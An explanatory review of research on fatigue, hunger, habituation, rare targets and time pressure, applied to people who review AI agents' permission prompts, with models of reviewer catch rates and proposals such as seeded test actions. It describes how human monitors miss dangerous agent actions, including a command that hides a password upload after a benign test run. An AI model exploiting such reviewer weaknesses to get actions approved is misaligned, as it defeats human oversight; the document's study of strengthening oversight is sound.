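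The model also implies that people will, on average, buy too much of a product that is hard to return if they have many chances to buy it. Someone whose enthusiasm for a product varies from day to day will overvalue it on good days and undervalue it on bad ones. The two mistakes are equally likely when there is only one chance to buy, but with many chances, a single good day is enough to lead to a purchase. The "don't ask again" option in a permission prompt is similar. A reviewer may ignore it a hundred times, but choosing it once in a moment of irritation creates a standing permission that still applies the next morning.

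### Choosing next week's snack

In *Predicting Hunger* (1998), Read and van Leeuwen offered free snacks to 200 employees of firms in Amsterdam. On the first visit, each person chose a snack to receive a week later, and the researchers said whether they would bring it just after lunch or late in the afternoon. They made the first visits at the same two times, which gave four groups of 50. The healthy options were apples and bananas, and the unhealthy ones were crisps, nuts and chocolate bars. When the researchers came back, they let everybody choose again.

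| State at first choice | State at delivery | Chose an unhealthy snack a week ahead | Chose one on the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry | Hungry | 78% | 92% |
| Full | Hungry | 56% | 88% |
| Hungry | Full | 42% | 82% |
| Full | Full | 26% | 70% |

(The last column follows from the paper's figures on how many people changed their minds.)

People took their future appetite into account, since those who expected a late-afternoon delivery chose more unhealthy snacks. But their present appetite also influenced them. For late-afternoon deliveries, when people expected to be hungry, 78% of those who were hungry when they chose picked something unhealthy, compared with 56% of those who were full. Hungry people also chose unhealthy snacks more often for deliveries after lunch, by 16 percentage points, so the error occurred in both directions.

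Loewenstein and colleagues suggest treating the choices of people in matching states as their true tastes. By that measure, the full people choosing for a time when they would be hungry moved 30 of the 52 points from one taste to the other, an α of about 0.42. The hungry people choosing for a time when they would be full had an α of about 0.31. These figures are rough because the formula describes one person's utility, not a group's percentages, but they suggest that people allow for more than half of the change.

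A larger shift happened between the advance choice and the choice on the day. Even among people who were full both times, the share choosing an unhealthy snack rose from 26% to 70%. Read and van Leeuwen attribute this to the extra weight that people give to whatever is immediate. They don't count it as an empathy gap, because these people could have predicted their later appetite from their present one. In their numerical example of the effect of immediacy, a healthy snack is worth 25 points at once and 200 later, and an unhealthy one is worth 100 at once and 100 later. A person who counts everything in the future at half its value will take the unhealthy snack at the moment of eating, by 150 to 125. When the same person chooses in advance, all the values are halved, and the healthy snack wins by 112.5 to 100.

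Checking a command similarly takes effort now and avoids trouble later, so a reviewer might overestimate their diligence even when they make the forecast in the same state in which they will work. The snack choosers may also have known that they would prefer chocolate on the day and tried to hold themselves to something better. In that case their advance choice was a preference or a rule rather than a prediction, and the experiment is better evidence of how well good intentions last than of how well people predict their own behavior.

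The intentions had some effect. Among people who had planned to eat fruit, 82% switched when they were hungry on the day, compared with 62 to 69% when they were full. The groups that had planned more healthily also chose somewhat more healthily than other groups with the same appetite on the day. Read and van Leeuwen noticed this only after the fact and suggest it for further research.

### Cravings, curiosity, labour and stage fright

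*Exploring the Cold-to-Hot Empathy Gap in Smokers* (Sayette et al., 2008) compared people's predictions with their later responses. The study divided 98 smokers into three groups. One group predicted, during a strong craving, how much they would value smoking in a second session, when they would be craving again. Another made the same prediction with little craving. A third attended only a high-craving session and made no prediction, as a check on whether predicting alters the later response, as it did among the voters in the previous section. The smokers who predicted with little craving underestimated how much they would value smoking, while those who predicted during a strong craving did not.

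The craving group predicted a state like their present one, so their result doesn't show that craving improves judgment in general. Craving smokers can err the other way when they predict their own cravings. *Metacognitive deficits are associated with lower sensitivity to preference reversals*, a study of nicotine dependence, mentions findings that they overestimate how much they will want cigarettes later.

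People also make this error when they can choose freely and the choice has consequences. Read and van Leeuwen describe an experiment in which participants chose between a chocolate bar and the answers to a general-knowledge quiz. Those who chose before attempting the quiz, and so weren't yet curious, were much more likely to take the chocolate. Nordgren reports that some students said they would mime in front of their class a week later for a small sum, but far fewer were willing when the day came.

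He also cites a 1984 study by Christensen-Szalanski of pregnant women who intended to give birth without anaesthesia. Most of them changed their minds during labour. Women who already had children changed their minds just as often, which suggests that people do not learn to predict a state by having been through it. The example isn't a pure test, though, because labour can be longer or harder than anyone could have foreseen, in which case changing one's mind is a response to new information.

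The research on sexual arousal is weaker evidence about conduct. Loewenstein, Nagin and Paternoster showed some men pornography and asked how likely they were to behave in a sexually aggressive way. Aroused men gave higher estimates than others. The study compared predictions with each other, so it shows that arousal changes what men expect of themselves but not which group's predictions were more accurate.

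### How people explain a lapse afterwards

Reviewers might correct their forecasts by remembering how earlier long sessions went, but they would have to recognise, once rested, how much fatigue had contributed to their mistakes. Nordgren, van der Pligt and van Harreveld tested this kind of recognition in three experiments in *Visceral Drives in Retrospect* (2006).

The first study included 78 students at the University of Amsterdam. Some did a tiring task, memorising nine-digit numbers for 10 or 20 minutes, and the rest did no task. They then read about a fictional student who had studied less than planned for a test. He blamed fatigue, while his parents suggested other reasons, such as lack of motivation. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average rating of fatigue as a cause was 4.00 among students who had done no task, 4.82 among those who had memorised numbers for 10 minutes, and 5.54 among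 those who had done so for 20. The ratings for discipline, motivation and willpower fell from 4.78 in the no-task group to 3.56 in the 20-minute group.

The second experiment, with 148 students, tested whether people can correct for their own state. The researchers asked some untired students to answer as if they were tired, and some tired students not to let it affect their answers. The instructions made no noticeable difference. The untired students still rated fatigue at 4.05 and the tired ones at 5.08.

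Nordgren concludes that forgetting to consider fatigue can't explain the gap, since the instructions had drawn everyone's attention to it. The change from 10 to 20 minutes supports him, because both groups must have been thinking about fatigue. But a brief instruction is a mild remedy, and more thorough ones have worked for a related error. Healthy people tend to underestimate the quality of life of patients with serious conditions. According to Loewenstein and colleagues, researchers have sometimes reduced this error by getting healthy people to think carefully about how patients adapt. That error concerns slow changes over months or years, so the same approach may not help with a feeling that comes and goes within a day.

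Only the third experiment was about people's own conduct, and it used pain instead of fatigue. Forty students took a memory test with one arm in water at about 5 °C. They recalled an average of 5.54 digits in the right order, compared with 6.40 for a group with an arm in room-temperature water, so the cold did impair them. The students dried off and spent ten minutes on another task, and then the researchers told them, falsely, that they had done badly on the memory test. Half put the arm back in the cold water before explaining their result. They rated the water's influence at 5.40, while the students who were now comfortable rated it at 4.42 and put more of the blame on their own qualities.

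The researchers could not check whether any of these ratings were right, because the fictional student had no true reason for his poor preparation and the feedback on the memory test was invented. Nordgren acknowledges that it is unclear how accurate the explanations are. Tired people may correctly see the influence of fatigue while rested people miss it, or tired people may blame everything on whatever sensation they have. The experiments show only that people's explanations change with their state.

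A reviewer who approves a harmful command late in the evening will usually look into it the next day, after a night's sleep. If the findings carry over to reviewers, the rested reviewer will tend to blame carelessness and resolve to concentrate harder, when a shorter session might have prevented the mistake. Their prediction of what they will approve on the next late evening would then be no more accurate than the last one.

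### Confidence in one's own stamina

People who overrate their self-control may also take fewer precautions. Nordgren calls this overrating "restraint bias" and tested it for fatigue with 72 students. One group memorised five nine-digit numbers, which took about two minutes, and the other memorised thirty. Both groups then rated how well they could overcome mental fatigue, averaging 5.60 out of 7 in the less tired group and 5.09 in the more tired one. The less tired group also planned to leave 59% of the next semester's studying until the last week of the semester, compared with 53% for the more tired group.

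The gap in confidence is fairly clear statistically, but the gap in study plans is only just large enough to make chance an unlikely explanation. Nordgren did not follow the students through the semester, so nobody knows whether the confident ones managed their fatigue as well as they expected, or whether the tired ones were too pessimistic.

He raised the same objection to his own study of sexual temptation. 54 men watched either an erotic film or a fashion show, then signed up for what they believed was a fertility study that would pay 500 euros for three weeks of abstinence. Each chose a penalty of up to 30 euros to pay if he failed. The aroused men rated their self-control lower and chose a higher penalty, 7.63 euros on average compared with 5.37. But no one had to abstain, so again the experiment can't show which group was realistic.

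A third experiment recorded what people did. Outside a cafeteria, researchers asked people to rank seven snacks and take one home. Anyone who brought the snack back uneaten a week later would get four euros and could keep it. Of the 79 people who meant to do this, those entering the cafeteria were hungry, and those leaving had eaten. The hungry group thought they had less control over their hunger than the other group did. They tended to take their second or third favourite snack, while the group that had eaten tended to take their first or second. A week later, 60% of the hungry group and 39% of the other group returned the snack.

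The difference in returns is suggestive but could be due to chance (p = 0.06). The researchers also recruited people who were already hungry or full instead of randomly assigning them to either state, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Still, the result fits the idea that people in a calm state overestimate their self-control and therefore expose themselves to temptation.

*The Restraint Bias* (2009), by Nordgren, van Harreveld and van der Pligt, adds evidence from smokers. The Psychologist describes its study of 55 people in a programme to quit smoking who had gone at least three weeks without a cigarette. Those who claimed more impulse control tended to make less effort to avoid temptations such as the company of other smokers, and those with an inflated view of their control were more likely to have relapsed after four months. This is a correlation, but the researchers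 also manipulated the belief. They told some smokers that they had high self-control and others that they had low self-control, then let them choose how much temptation to face while watching a film. Scientific American reports that the first group typically chose to hold a cigarette throughout and lit up three times as often as the second.

In that experiment, the belief led people to take the risk. A reviewer who is sure of their stamina might similarly decline a break, take a double shift or turn off a safeguard meant for tired people, which would make their forecast less likely to come true.

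### Decisions, plans and ratings

Fatigue is the strained state that matters most in a long review session, but the experiments on it are among the least direct.

| Study | State | Participants | What the researchers recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read and van Leeuwen | Hunger | 200 | Snack choices a week ahead and on the day |
| *Exploring the Cold-to-Hot Empathy Gap in Smokers* | Craving | 98 | Predicted and later value of smoking |
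| Nordgren, cafeteria study | Hunger | 79 | Self-control ratings, snack choice, returned snacks |
| Nordgren, abstinence study | Sexual arousal | 54 | Self-control ratings, size of a penalty |
| Nordgren, ice-water study | Pain | 40 | Explanations of one's own test result |
| Nordgren, first two explanation studies | Fatigue | 78 and 148 | Explanations of a fictional student's conduct |
| Nordgren, study-plan experiment | Fatigue | 72 | Self-control ratings, study plans |

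No participant in the three fatigue experiments predicted a decision while rested and then made it while tired. The fatigue was also mild, since participants memorised digits for 20 minutes or less. A full day of reviewing could widen the gap, as may be suggested by the difference between the 10-minute and 20-minute groups, or it could make the decline so obvious that people start to allow for it.

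### Asking the tired person instead

If rested people predict badly because they can't recall what tiredness feels like, an obvious remedy is to ask them to predict while they are tired. The smokers who were already craving a cigarette when they predicted a later craving support this. Nordgren's cafeteria customers do too, since those with a more modest view of themselves had better results.

Being in one state does not necessarily help people predict how they will behave in another. Nordgren found that hungry people had no more insight into fatigue than people who were neither hungry nor tired. He also reports that moderately tired or hungry people have difficulty appreciating a more severe form of the same state, so a reviewer who is slightly tired at three in the afternoon may still misjudge how they will behave at ten at night.

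Feeling tired is also different from knowing how badly one is doing. In the fatigue experiments, Nordgren asked students how tiring the task had been or how much control they had over fatigue, but did not compare their answers with their scores. A reviewer may admit to being exhausted and still believe they are catching almost every dangerous command. Researchers could check this by asking reviewers at the end of a session how many seeded actions they had rejected, then comparing the estimates with the log. Repeating this after short and long sessions would show whether reviewers' estimates fall as fast as their catch rates.

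A tired reviewer who judges their own condition accurately may still not act prudently. Hungry people in Amsterdam offices chose more chocolate for the following week, while hungry people outside the cafeteria chose a less tempting snack, possibly because the cafeteria customers would lose four euros if they gave in and the office workers had nothing comparable at stake. Similarly, a tired reviewer who is offered only relief from the prompts may well grant a standing permission. If they also stand to lose something by missing a dangerous command, they may be more willing than a rested colleague to hand the remaining prompts to someone else.

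## What long sessions do to decisions

A rested reviewer who says they will check every command in a long session will be wrong only if the session changes what they do. Psychologists have looked for such changes in laboratory experiments on self-control and in the records of judges, nurses and doctors, but the evidence is much weaker than the idea's popularity suggests. Reviewers who aren't exhausted can also check less carefully because prompts are repetitive or dangerous ones are rare.

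### Self-control as a limited resource

In 1998 Baumeister and colleagues proposed that self-control, the capacity to override an impulse or habit, works like a limited resource, so using it on one task leaves less for the next. They called this "ego depletion". If they were right, a reviewer who had resisted the urge to click through at each of a hundred prompts would find that urge harder to resist at the next one.

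In the usual experiment, people do two tasks in a row. The first task demands self-control for only half of them, and researchers compare how the two halves do on the second. Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2016) report in *Misguided Effort with Elusive Implications, and Sifting Signal from Noise* that their earlier meta-analysis of published studies found an effect of d = 0.62, meaning the group averages differed by 0.62 standard deviations. That analysis pooled 198 tests from 83 studies, according to *Understanding Performance Decrements in a Letter-Canceling Task*. But journals are more likely to publish small studies that find an effect, and when Carter and colleagues corrected for this, their estimate was close to zero.

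Hagger and Chatzisarantis then led a replication in 23 laboratories with 2,141 participants, which found an effect size of 0.04. Participants first had to cross out only certain instances of the letter "e" in a text. Dang (2016) doubted that this task was depleting in *A Multilab Preregistered Replication of the Ego-Depletion Effect*. In the original version, people got used to crossing out every "e" and then had to break the habit, whereas participants in the replication only had to follow complicated rules. Discover's *The End of Ego Depletion Theory* quotes Baumeister and Vohs as saying that they had approved the procedure under pressure and never considered it a definitive test. They promised to run their own.

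*A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues, 2021) reported results from 36 laboratories and 3,531 participants. Twenty laboratories used the letter task with the habit restored, then timed how long people kept trying to trace figures, two of which were impossible. The other sixteen asked people to write about a recent trip, half of them without using the letters A or N, and then to estimate things like the number of seeds in a watermelon. The combined effect was 0.06, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.02 to 0.14. An effect of that size means that a randomly chosen person from the depleted group would do worse than one from the other group about 52% of the time, where 50% means no difference.

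A more demanding first task didn't produce a larger effect. People found writing without A and N far more effortful than ordinary writing (d = 3.09), but their later estimates were almost equally good (0.01). The letter task was only somewhat more effortful than its easy version (0.46), but the effect on the later tracing task was larger (0.12).

Some doubt remains because the researchers excluded 30% of participants under rules set beforehand, and with everyone included the effect was 0.08 and statistically significant. The effect also seemed larger among people who reported more fatigue, although the researchers had not planned that analysis as a test. In their reply, *Again, No Evidence for or Against the Existence of Ego Depletion* (2021), Englert and Bertrams concluded that the study did not settle the question.

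For a reviewer, the more serious limitation is that the first tasks lasted only 5 to 15 minutes and made people only slightly more tired (3.29 against 2.89 on a seven-point scale). Longer work noticeably affects how people feel. *The waning willpower* (Lindner, Retelsdorf and colleagues, 2025) followed 2,094 trainees through three 140-minute tests in mathematics and science, and the trainees' sense of control over their own thinking declined during each test. That decline doesn't show that long sessions change people's decisions, and the best evidence on decisions comes from people at work.

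### The parole judges

The best-known evidence comes from *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011), which examined 1,112 rulings that eight Israeli judges made over 50 days, mostly on parole requests. The judges heard 14 to 35 cases a day, at about six minutes each, and breaks for a morning snack and lunch divided the day into three sessions. They granted about 65% of requests at the start of each session and almost none at the end.

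Danziger and colleagues suggested that judges who have made many decisions fall back on the easiest one, which is refusing the prisoner's request. Refusals took 5.2 minutes on average and approvals 7.4, and the written verdicts for refusals were about half as long. With permission prompts, the easiest answer is usually yes, so the same tendency would make a tired reviewer approve more.

This explanation works only if the cases at the end of a session resemble those at the start. Danziger and colleagues argued that they did, because the order depended mostly on when the prisoners' lawyers arrived, and the lawyers couldn't see the hearings. The judge chose when to take a break without knowing the details of the next case. The seriousness of the crime and the prisoner's record showed no pattern that could explain the decline.

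Weinshall-Margel and Shapard interviewed people involved in the hearings, including a judge, and reached a different conclusion. They reported that prisoners without a lawyer usually went last in each session and were less likely to get parole. Danziger and colleagues replied that the decline remained after they accounted for legal representation, but Glöckner (2016) points out in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited* that they did not report whether it was still as steep.

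Glöckner raised another objection, which applies even if the cases arrive in random order. He simulated a judge who never tires and decides every case correctly, but who won't start a case that looks too long to finish before the break. With five minutes left, 46% of the cases the judge would refuse are short enough to fit, compared with 12% of those the judge would approve. Only about 13% of the cases that still fit succeed, compared with 36% of all requests. The longer cases move to the start of the next session and raise the approval rate there. The simulated approval rates fell about as steeply as the real ones.

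The simulation shows only that the pattern could arise this way. The explanation requires judges to have some idea of how long the next case will take, but Danziger and colleagues say the judges had no details in advance. Glöckner answers that the amount of paperwork or the presence of a lawyer might have told them enough. When he removed this foresight from the simulation, the decline disappeared. It returned, still without foresight, when he made successive rulings slightly similar and dropped the last 5% of cases in each session, as Danziger and colleagues had done for their graph.

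Glöckner calculates that a fall from 65% to 5% corresponds to a d of 1.96, more than thirty times the effect in the 36 laboratories. Real work may well be more tiring than a laboratory task, but a difference that large is a reason to suspect the data. A later study of 39,157 arraignments (court appearances at which a judge decides on release or bail) found timing effects that *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* (Choudhury and Saravanan, 2026) calls "small and inconsistent". The judges may have become somewhat stricter as a session went on, but there is little reason to expect a reviewer's decisions to change as much as the famous graph suggests.

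### Nurses on the telephone

The idea behind the parole study is now called decision fatigue, meaning that making many decisions leaves later ones worse or more reliant on shortcuts. The most careful field test of it is *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare* (2025), by Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues. They studied a Swedish telephone service where nurses rate how urgently each caller needs care, from "wait" to "immediately". They developed their tests on older records and published the plan before obtaining the new data, which covered 231,076 calls and 174 nurses.

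The researchers predicted that tired nurses would give higher urgency ratings, as the safe choice, and would more often give their usual rating for each kind of complaint. They tested this between 13:00 and 17:00, when the morning and afternoon shifts overlap. Morning-shift nurses had worked an average of 6.5 hours and taken about 26 calls, while afternoon-shift nurses had worked little more than half an hour. Both groups took calls from the same queue, in an order that nobody chose.

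Across 9,648 calls, tired nurses gave nearly the same urgency ratings as less tired nurses. The tired nurses' ratings were 0.05 standard deviations higher, with a 95% interval from just below zero to 0.10. Their odds of choosing their usual rating were 7% higher, but the interval ran from 6% lower to 20% higher. Ratings before and after breaks of 8 to 40 minutes also differed only slightly, in the opposite direction from the prediction. In all four tests, the data were at least 22 times more likely if fatigue had no effect than if it had the predicted effect.

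The study gives good reason to doubt that an ordinary working day changes such decisions much, though it can't exclude a small change. It also doesn't measure catch rates, because nobody checked whether the ratings were right. If tired nurses rated some callers as too urgent and as many others as not urgent enough, the average would stay the same even though the nurses had become worse at telling urgent cases from minor ones. The comparison with each nurse's usual rating would reveal only some such errors. The nurses also had software that guided them through the symptoms, which may have prevented lapses.

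### Doctors and financial analysts

Other researchers have found that decisions change over the day. *Assessing Decision Fatigue in General Practitioners' Prescribing Decisions Using the Australian BEACH* (Maier, Powell and colleagues, 2024) analysed 262,456 visits to 2,909 Australian family doctors. The researchers expected doctors to prescribe more of the drugs that patients ask for, such as antibiotics, and fewer preventive drugs that take some explaining, such as statins for high cholesterol. *Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians* (Gutman, Eskenazi Anoshi and colleagues, 2026) examined about two million visits to 317 doctors in Israeli military clinics.

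| Decision | Study | Change over the day |
|---|---|---|
| Antibiotics, any complaint | Maier and colleagues | Odds up 8.7% for every 15 patients |
| Statins | Maier and colleagues | Odds down about 21% for every 15 patients |
| Osteoporosis drugs | Maier and colleagues | Odds down 25% for every 15 patients |
| Opioids | Maier and colleagues | No clear change |
| Antibiotics for colds and similar infections | Gutman and colleagues | No consistent trend |
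| Sick leave | Gutman and colleagues | 12.4% of visits at 8:00, 8.0% at 16:00 |
| Emergency referrals | Gutman and colleagues | 2.3% of visits at 8:00, 3.0% at 16:00 |

The Australian results for antibiotics, statins and osteoporosis drugs held up in a second set of records from 2000 to 2003. They are the best evidence for decision fatigue here, and the changes are large enough to matter to patients. But the mix of patients may also have changed over the day. Someone who wakes with a fever and gets the last free appointment is more likely to need an antibiotic than someone who booked a routine check weeks ago. Maier and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, among other things, but these adjustments don't fully account for why people came.

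The same problem affects the Israeli study, which compared visits hour by hour. Soldiers who feel too ill to work probably go to the clinic in the morning, which would explain why sick leave is most common then. Antibiotic prescribing for respiratory infections, where earlier research gave the clearest prediction, showed no steady trend.

Financial analysts' forecasts also seem to get worse over the day. Choudhury and Saravanan summarise a study of 605,835 earnings forecasts, in which analysts were less accurate and relied more on shortcuts after issuing many forecasts on the same day. Unlike a prescription, a forecast eventually turns out right or wrong, so this is evidence that quality declined, not only that habits changed. But the analysts issued their forecasts for important firms earlier in the day. If they prepared those more carefully, the later ones would have been worse even without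 fatigue.

Kruer, Boyd and colleagues (2025), in *Decision fatigue in hospital medicine*, looked for fatigue that builds up over a week. They followed 43 hospital doctors over 1,306 working days and counted days with a possible error, such as a laxative and an antidiarrhoeal for the same patient. Such days were no more common at the end of a run of shifts, but the odds of one rose 10.7% for each additional patient a doctor had. Most of that increase could simply reflect more chances for error. If every patient carries the same small risk and a doctor with 13 patients has a 23% chance of at least one error that day, a fourteenth patient raises the odds by about 9% even if the doctor is just as careful.

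### Why a log of past decisions can mislead

In the study by Andersson and colleagues, nurses gave the highest urgency rating to 14.8% of calls at around 8:00, 19.3% at 18:00 and 21.1% at midnight. People who phone at night may be more seriously ill, because those with minor complaints can see a doctor during the day. The researchers could easily have concluded from these figures alone that nurses become more cautious as they tire, which is the opposite of what they reported.

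Researchers can also interpret many different patterns as fatigue after seeing the results. They can measure fatigue by time of day, the number of decisions or the time since a break, and count either more prescriptions or fewer as a sign of it. Gutman and colleagues interpret fewer days of sick leave and more emergency referrals as signs of the same tendency to choose the convenient option. With so many possible patterns, a dataset will often contain one that fits, which is why Andersson and colleagues committed to specific predictions beforehand.

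A log of permission prompts has the same weaknesses. Suppose a reviewer always rejects 5% of unfamiliar commands and 1% of routine ones. If half of the commands are unfamiliar in the first hour but only a tenth in the last, the rejection rate falls from 3% to 1.4%, although the reviewer hasn't changed. Standing permissions can hide a real decline in scrutiny, because they remove routine commands from the later prompts and leave the ones reviewers should reject most often. A company could avoid both problems with the Swedish design by sending prompts from one queue at random to reviewers who have just started and to others near the end of a shift, then comparing answers given in the same hour.

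### Habituation to security warnings

Computer users become habituated to security warnings because many look alike and usually nothing bad follows. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Vance, Jenkins and colleagues tracked this habituation over a working week with brain scans and eye tracking. Responses to repeated warnings weakened within each day and recovered only partly by the next.

They also ran a three-week field experiment in which people installed apps on their phones and saw warnings about the permissions each app wanted, which is close to what a reviewer of agents sees. People heeded the warnings less and less, but the decline was much slower when the warnings kept changing their appearance. A break helps somewhat and a changing display helps more, but neither solves the problem permanently.

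Habituation affects whether the reviewer looks at a prompt, which makes it harder to separate discrimination (d′) from readiness to approve (c). Take the rested reviewer from the earlier example, who catches 60% of dangerous actions with 5% false alarms. If this reviewer begins to approve every second prompt unread, both rates halve, to 30% and 2.5%. As a result, d′ falls from 1.90 to 1.44 and c rises from 0.70 to 1.24. The reviewer still judges the prompts they read just as well and just as strictly, but the overall figures make them look both less able and more lenient. Measuring how long each prompt stays open could help identify the unread ones.

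### Loss of vigilance over a watch

During the Second World War, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators missed signals late in a watch. His paper *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948) describes an experiment in which people watched a pointer move around a blank dial in small steps and responded when it occasionally made a double step. They missed about 15% of the double steps in the first half hour and more than 25% in each later half hour. Most of the decline therefore came early, well before a normal working day would have tired them.

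Mackworth also found remedies. People who alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest stayed close to their initial performance, and so did people who were told after each signal whether they had caught it. Telephoning people in the middle of the watch to ask them to do better also restored their performance for a while. This suggests that they could still see the signals but were trying less hard or had become less willing to respond.

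Discrimination can decline too. Parasuraman (1979), in *Memory Load and Event Rate Control Sensitivity Decrements in Sustained Attention*, found that it fell when events came quickly and people had to compare each one with something they held in memory. Reviewing an agent can involve both conditions, because a reviewer must remember what the task allowed in order to recognise overreach, and a busy agent may send several prompts a minute. These experiments provide little evidence about a reviewer who gets one prompt every twenty minutes while doing other work.

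### Rare targets

People are more likely to miss things that seldom appear. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures, a task they compared to screening luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one in a hundred did. They also gave up searching sooner when tools were rare.

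The main cause seems to be a higher threshold for reporting a target, and up to a point this is reasonable. Let p be the share of actions that are dangerous. If a miss costs as much as a false alarm, the reviewer who wants the lowest total cost should set the threshold at

c = ln[(1 − p)/p] ÷ d′

With a d′ of 2 and half of the actions dangerous, the best threshold, c, is 0, and the reviewer catches 84% of the dangerous actions. If only 1% are dangerous, c rises to 2.30 and the catch rate falls to about 10%, even though the reviewer is just as alert and skilled. Missing a dangerous action is usually far worse than refusing a harmless one. If it is 99 times worse, the best threshold is 0 even at 1%, but the reviewer must then refuse 16% of acceptable actions, which few people would put up with for long.

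A break can't fix misses caused by the rarity of dangerous actions, because the actions are just as rare afterwards. In later experiments, Wolfe and colleagues found that short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, made people catch more of the rare ones for a time, but also led to more false alarms. Planting dangerous test actions in the review queue might do the same for reviewers.

Some misses may also happen because people answer too soon. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, argued that people get so used to answering "no" that they press the key before they have finished looking. When participants could correct their last answer, most of the extra misses of rare targets disappeared. In later studies with harder searches, many misses remained, so letting reviewers take back an approval would probably help only with dangers they notice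 a moment too late.

### Overriding hospital alerts

Hospital software warns doctors about problems such as dangerous drug combinations, and they can usually dismiss the warning. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues, found that doctors overrode 49% to 96% of such alerts. People in medicine call this "alert fatigue", though many alerts concern a risk that the doctor already knows about and has good reason to accept. In a 2014 study of outpatient care, Nanji and colleagues judged about half of the overrides appropriate.

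Ancker and colleagues (2017) tried to separate the possible causes in *Effects of Workload, Work Complexity, and Repeated Alerts on Alert Fatigue*. They used three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians. The number of patients clinicians saw made no clear difference to how often they accepted alerts, which counts against general exhaustion as the cause. But each additional reminder in the same visit made them 30% less likely to accept one, and they also accepted fewer when more reminders were repeats for the same patient. Acceptance of newly introduced reminders didn't decline over time, as it should have if clinicians had simply become used to them.

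Clinicians may have become more ready to override alerts because they learned that many contained no new information. If so, the change is understandable, and rest or a brighter display would do little to reverse it. Removing the uninformative alerts should help more, since the remaining ones would be more likely to deserve attention. But the override rate alone can't show whether clinicians still recognise the important alerts.

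## What time pressure does to an approval

A doctor may lose little by quickly dismissing an alert they have seen many times before. But a deadline also shortens the decisions that need thought, and it affects rested reviewers as well as tired ones.

### The speed-accuracy trade-off

Faster answers tend to be less accurate, which psychologists call the speed-accuracy trade-off. According to *Probabilistic causal reasoning under time pressure*, it appears between fast and slow people, between conditions that allow more or less time, and between one person's faster and slower answers in the same condition. Only comparing conditions can isolate the effect of a deadline, because people who choose to answer quickly may also be less careful in other ways.

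Time pressure reduces accuracy more in some tasks than in others. In an experiment in *Dynamic influences on static measures of metacognition*, 32 people judged whether a cloud of dots was moving left or right. When told to be fast, they took 650 milliseconds on average instead of 832, and were right 76.2% of the time instead of 78.8%. The drop was much larger in *The PERFORM Study*, where medical residents answering questions about obstetrics and gynaecology got 73.2% right with unlimited time and 49.6% under a time limit.

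Time pressure may also increase some kinds of mistakes more than others. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, people under low time pressure were right 90.4% of the time, compared with 83.7% for people under high pressure. The high-pressure group's miss rate was 9.4 percentage points higher, and its false-alarm rate was 4.0 points higher. If people who review agents respond the same way, a deadline will lower their catch rate by more than it raises their false-alarm rate.

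### A model of a hurried decision

The drift-diffusion model, which psychologists use to explain quick choices between two options, shows how this could happen. It treats a decision as the gradual accumulation of noisy evidence. Suppose a reviewer's evidence about an action starts at a point z and moves up and down as they examine the prompt. If it falls to 0 first, they reject the action. If it rises to a first, they approve it. The chance of approval is

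P = (1 − exp(−2vz/s²)) ÷ (1 − exp(−2va/s²))

where

- a is the distance between the two boundaries, so a larger a means that the reviewer demands more evidence before deciding;
- z is the starting point, between 0 and a, and a z above the midpoint represents a habit of approving;
- v is the drift, the average movement of the evidence per unit of time, which is positive when the evidence favours approval and negative when it favours rejection;
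- s is the amount of random noise in the evidence;
- exp(x) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x.

To derive the formula, let P(x) be the chance of eventual approval when the evidence stands at x. A moment later the evidence will have moved a little, but the average of P over all the places it might have moved to must still equal P(x). For small steps with drift v and noise s, this means that

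v P′(x) + (s²/2) P″(x) = 0

The chance of approval is 0 at the lower boundary and 1 at the upper one. Only one solution meets both conditions, and setting x = z in it gives the formula above. The average decision time is (aP − z)/v.

Suppose a dangerous action has v = −1 and s = 1, and the reviewer's habit of approving puts z at 0.7a. Under time pressure, the reviewer decides on less evidence, so a shrinks. The table also includes an acceptable action with v = +1, which provides the false-alarm rate needed to calculate d′ (how well the reviewer tells the two kinds of action apart) and c (how far they lean towards approval).

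| a | Average time on the dangerous action | Dangerous action approved | Acceptable action rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.82 | 29% | 4% | 2.27 | 0.58 |
| 1 | 0.22 | 48% | 13% | 1.19 | 0.54 |
| 0.5 | 0.06 | 59% | 20% | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| close to 0 | close to 0 | 70% | 30% | 0 | 0.52 |

These parameters are illustrative, not drawn from data on reviewers, and the unit of time is arbitrary, so the pattern matters more than the exact values. As a shrinks, the evidence has less influence, and the chance of approval approaches z/a, the reviewer's habit. A stronger habit, with z at 0.9a, would raise that limit from 70% to 90%.

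In this example, haste makes the reviewer much worse at telling dangerous actions from acceptable ones but hardly changes how far they lean towards approval. They approve more dangerous actions and reject more acceptable ones. The increase in rejections seems doubtful for permission prompts, because a refusal usually delays the work further. A hurried reviewer might therefore also move z closer to a, which would raise approvals of both dangerous and acceptable actions. A log with enough seeded actions could show whether this shift occurs.

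The model also covers prompts that nobody reads. A reviewer who doesn't read the prompt gets no evidence from it, so v is 0 and the chance of approval is z/a, however large a is. Giving the reviewer more time therefore helps only if they use it to read.

Reading a command is also less uniform than watching dots. A long command might begin by running the test suite and end by uploading a file of passwords. Because the early evidence favours approval, a reviewer with a small a might approve the command before reaching the end. The model assumes a constant drift, so it would underestimate how much harm haste causes in such a case.

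People may need less evidence to agree with advice than to reject it. In *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support* (2025), Van Maanen, Bachmann and colleagues ran two experiments with 46 participants each. Participants looked at X-rays alongside advice, supposedly from an AI or from other humans, on whether a bone was broken, and pressed a key to agree or disagree. The researchers fitted a related model in which the evidence for each answer accumulates separately and the first to reach its threshold wins. In the first experiment, when AI advice was wrong, the estimated distance to the threshold was 2.84 for agreeing and 4.57 for disagreeing.

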